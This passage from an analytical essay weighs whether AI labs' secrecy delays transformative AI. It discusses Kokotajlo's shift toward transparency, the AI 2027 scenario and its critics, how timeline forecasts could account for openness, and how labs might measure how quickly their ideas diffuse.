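Secrecy might also gain time by giving the leading developer a long enough lead to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If a less careful rival is close behind, stopping for six months means losing the race. Aschenbrenner similarly thought that a lead of one or two years would leave room for caution and that a lead of one or two months would not. Secrecy would delay transformative AI in this way only if the leader chose to wait.

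### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the AI race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He once expected rivals to speed up when a milestone was announced, but now thinks they will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public is told, much as Soviet spies knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did.

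Kokotajlo's main worries about secrecy are that too few people would check whether an AGI was safe and that those in charge could seize power. He wants companies to publish their internal test results and safety arguments, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to their latest models, but he does not want them to release the weights. His change of mind does not commit him to the kind of openness that matters most for timing, because a company could do all this without publishing its training methods.

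Kokotajlo's belief about rivals has some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint.

"Regardless" is probably too strong, though. A lab that already works as hard as it can may still change what it works on, as when GPT-3 led other labs to build larger language models sooner. And if executives would slow down once their rivals did, their pace depends on what they know about one another. Kokotajlo himself thinks a serious slowdown would need international coordination.

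### Scenarios and timeline models

Kokotajlo was also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years. In it, a fictional American company uses its best models to speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. The company begins to pull away from other frontier labs by late 2025 because its better models help it produce more training data and ideas. In reality, the leading labs were still overtaking each other then.

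The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t…* complains that *AI 2027* mentions open source only once, in passing, and that another popular scenario, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, does not mention it at all. Kokotajlo replied that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant once AI was rapidly improving itself. He accepted that a minor lab might release an equivalent of the story's February 2027 model in 2028, but said that far more capable systems would be in use by then.

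That is a reasonable answer if open models only copy what the leader has already done. One commenter on the post suggested that a single good paper might show many labs at once how to turn a mid-sized model into a weak AGI, which would matter more for the first date. Developers had similarly copied reasoning methods within months of o1, in one case by retraining a small model for about $4,500.

No well-known model for forecasting AI timelines appears to have an input for how much developers share. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model, which Epoch AI's staff trusted most of the five models they compared, uses the price of compute, spending on it, the amount needed and the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount. The forecast behind *AI 2027* extrapolates the length of the tasks AI can complete and allows for AI speeding up research. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, simulates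 how people, AI and compute combine to produce progress at a leading developer.

Openness can still affect these forecasts through the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster measures a threefold gain a year in a period when developers published freely, and thinks secrecy will make the same gain take 1.5 times as long. The forecast should then use a rate of 3^(1/1.5), or about 2.1-fold a year. A trend measured since 2023 needs no such correction, because the leading labs were already secretive and the data include any resulting delay. A model that mixes data from both periods needs a partial correction, but nobody knows how large.

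### Judging a comparison nobody has seen

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. Someone who predicts benchmark scores finds out within months, but Chollet can never find out when AGI would have arrived if OpenAI had kept publishing. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence of skill at answering such counterfactual questions. Agreement among experts adds little evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and rumours.

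Many of them also have a stake in the answer. Chollet and Knoop's prize pays only people who make their solution or paper public, and the owner of the *Situational Awareness* scorecard runs a website that tracks such predictions. That is a reason to look at their arguments rather than count how many of them agree. It doesn't make them wrong, since people often start projects because of what they already believe.

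People inside the leading labs know things that modelers have to assume. They can say how often a rival's paper saved them work, how many of their experiments turned out to repeat someone else's, and which of their own secrets they expect to last. Narrow questions like these are easier to answer than how many years secrecy delays transformative AI. Cottier, for example, asked how many weeks OpenAI's code would have saved particular teams, and could compare the answers with how long those teams took.

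Labs could score some of these judgements. Researchers could write down when they expect a rival to find each of the lab's unpublished ideas, then record when it appears in a paper or a new employee describes it. After a year or two, the lab would have its own measurements of the diffusion lag, including for ideas that leave no visible trace in a product, though it would have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.
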